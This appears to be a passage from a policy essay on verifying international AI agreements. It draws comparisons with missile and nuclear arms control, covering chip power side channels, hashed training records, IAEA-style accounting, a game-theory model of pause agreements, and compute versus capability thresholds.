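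Measurement of the chips is improving. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that classifying the work reliably was very difficult even with good data on hardware use. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip for five seconds at a time. From these recordings, he could distinguish training, running a finished model, and work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, on models he had not used to develop the method.

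Accuracy of 97% is impressive for one chip on a laboratory bench, but it would produce many false alarms if forbidden training is rare. Suppose one chip in a hundred is training and the test is right 97% of the time, whatever the chip is doing. About three of every four chips it flags would not be training. Repeated readings would reduce the error if the mistakes were independent. Even a perfect test of this kind would show only that a chip was training something.

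Several of the proposals would also check a declared training run itself. A developer would keep a record of its data, code and results, and give inspectors a short string of characters computed from that record. Inspectors could later use the string to check that nobody had altered the record, but could not use it to work out what the record contained. They could then rerun parts of the training in a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured, and apply agreed tests there. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on computing in data centres could not be verified in 2025, but might be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues outline six largely separate ways to check compliance, including network monitors, power sensors and whistleblower programmes, and warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

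The neutral data centre is meant to avoid the problem that defeated the 1964 missile talks, where inspection would have exposed too much. Harack and colleagues (2026), in *AI Verification*, hope that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. They also advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit later. North Korea tests missile motors at its satellite launch site, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards launch satellites near a solid-motor plant, so neither state could easily invite inspectors to its launch site without also showing them its motor facilities.

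Purpose is much harder to verify. Baker and colleagues come closest to a method with a hypothetical ban on large models specialised for military work, which they suggest writing as a rule on training data, such as a limit on the use of weapons data. If an inspector found such data, it would be good evidence of a military purpose, because few commercial products need data on warheads. Its absence would prove little, since a general model can learn a great deal that is useful to an army from public text. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that small models, which fall outside their scheme, may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

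The same working paper suggests that if sellers could verify how foreign buyers use advanced chips, the United States might not have to ban sales to whole countries. This would address a problem American export officials described in 2022, that they often could not tell what a buyer wanted the chips for. The check would work better against a forbidden kind of training than against a forbidden customer, who might receive the finished model.

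Many AI governance proposals borrow from the IAEA, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one by one. The IAEA works to ensure that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes, and AI has no comparable check on purpose. But IAEA inspectors rely heavily on accounting for material. Uranium that goes into a bomb is missing from the civilian plant, so a count can reveal the diversion. A model that an army copies is still on the company's computers, so a count would not reveal the copying. The method could still work for chips, which can go missing.

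People are the remaining source, since an engineer may know that a "commercial" project has a military customer, just as Y. J. Rao knew in 1972 that he was studying missiles inside India's space organisation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness uncertain because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If the government is hedging, even an honest employee can't report a decision it has not made.

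For this reason the most ambitious proposals do not depend on a system's purpose. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, on a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it for safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises Plan A, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of the best human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. A pause would apply equally to companies that supply hospitals and those that supply armies, much as the MTCR's founders treated satellite launchers as missiles.

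*Agreements Have a Clock* uses a game-theory model to examine when such a pause would last. Both countries gain from lower risk and lower costs, but each is tempted to advance in secret. If the two are equally matched, the agreement holds only if a country that cheated would need a long lead before its advantage became decisive. Inspectors who take six months to notice a violation would be fast enough if a decisive lead took two years to build, but too slow if it took two months.

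### Lines on capability and lines on computing

The MTCR's limits are based on payload and range, which describe what a rocket can do. AI laws have mostly based theirs on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, which measures an input to the model rather than its capabilities.

| Rule | Line | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MTCR, 1987 | 500 kg carried 300 km | Members should normally refuse to export the rocket |
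| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 calculations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 calculations | The law presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and adds duties |
| US export rule, January 2025 (dropped in May 2025) | 10^26 calculations | Exports of closed model weights needed a licence |

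Engineers can calculate a rocket's payload and range from its design. The Missile Technology Control Regime set its threshold in 1987 at 500 kg carried over 300 km, and reaching that range takes the same speed now as it did then. No equation predicts an AI model's abilities from its design, so lawmakers chose a threshold based on training compute, which developers know before they start. This gives regulators advance notice, and the figure is hard to dispute when the developer's records are honest.

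The drawback of a fixed computing threshold is that it covers less over time, because developers need less computing for the same ability as methods improve. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 10^26 calculations in 2025 would take about 10^25 by mid-2028, and a law that kept the old number would no longer cover an equally capable model. Baker and colleagues let their threshold move with the hardware. They define large-scale work as thousands of high-end chips running for months, and avoid tying it to today's leading chips because consumer hardware may one day match them. Because their threshold rises with the frontier, a model that was alarming in 2025 could fall outside the rules by 2030 while remaining just as dangerous.

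Training compute is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do, because some recent models improve by reasoning for longer over each question, which uses computing after training. A compute threshold also covers harmless projects, since a huge model that generates video would cross it as easily as one that writes malicious software. The 2023 order's lower threshold for biological data was an attempt to account for subject matter. It came closer to distinguishing models by purpose than any other rule in the table, but it would still have covered a vaccine company that trained a model above the threshold.

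The MTCR has gaps of its own. A state with a light warhead needs a payload of less than the regime's 500 kg threshold. The threshold also does not account for re-entry and accuracy, which determine whether a launcher would make a useful weapon, and the regime does not restrict what a country builds for itself. It does cover a launcher as small as India's SLV-3, as a rule about capability should, since India later built a missile on the SLV-3's first stage.

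A rule on AI capability would have to rely on tests of the finished model, such as those behind OpenAI's Critical label for Astra. These tests come only after the developer has built the capability the rule covers. They can prove that a model has an ability, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, as Harack and colleagues argue of negative claims in general. A satellite launch is similarly one-sided evidence, because it shows only the minimum a rocket can do.

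OpenAI itself assigned the label. A foreign government could confirm the label only by testing the model with its safeguards switched off, and OpenAI would have good reason to refuse access, because that is the version an army would want.
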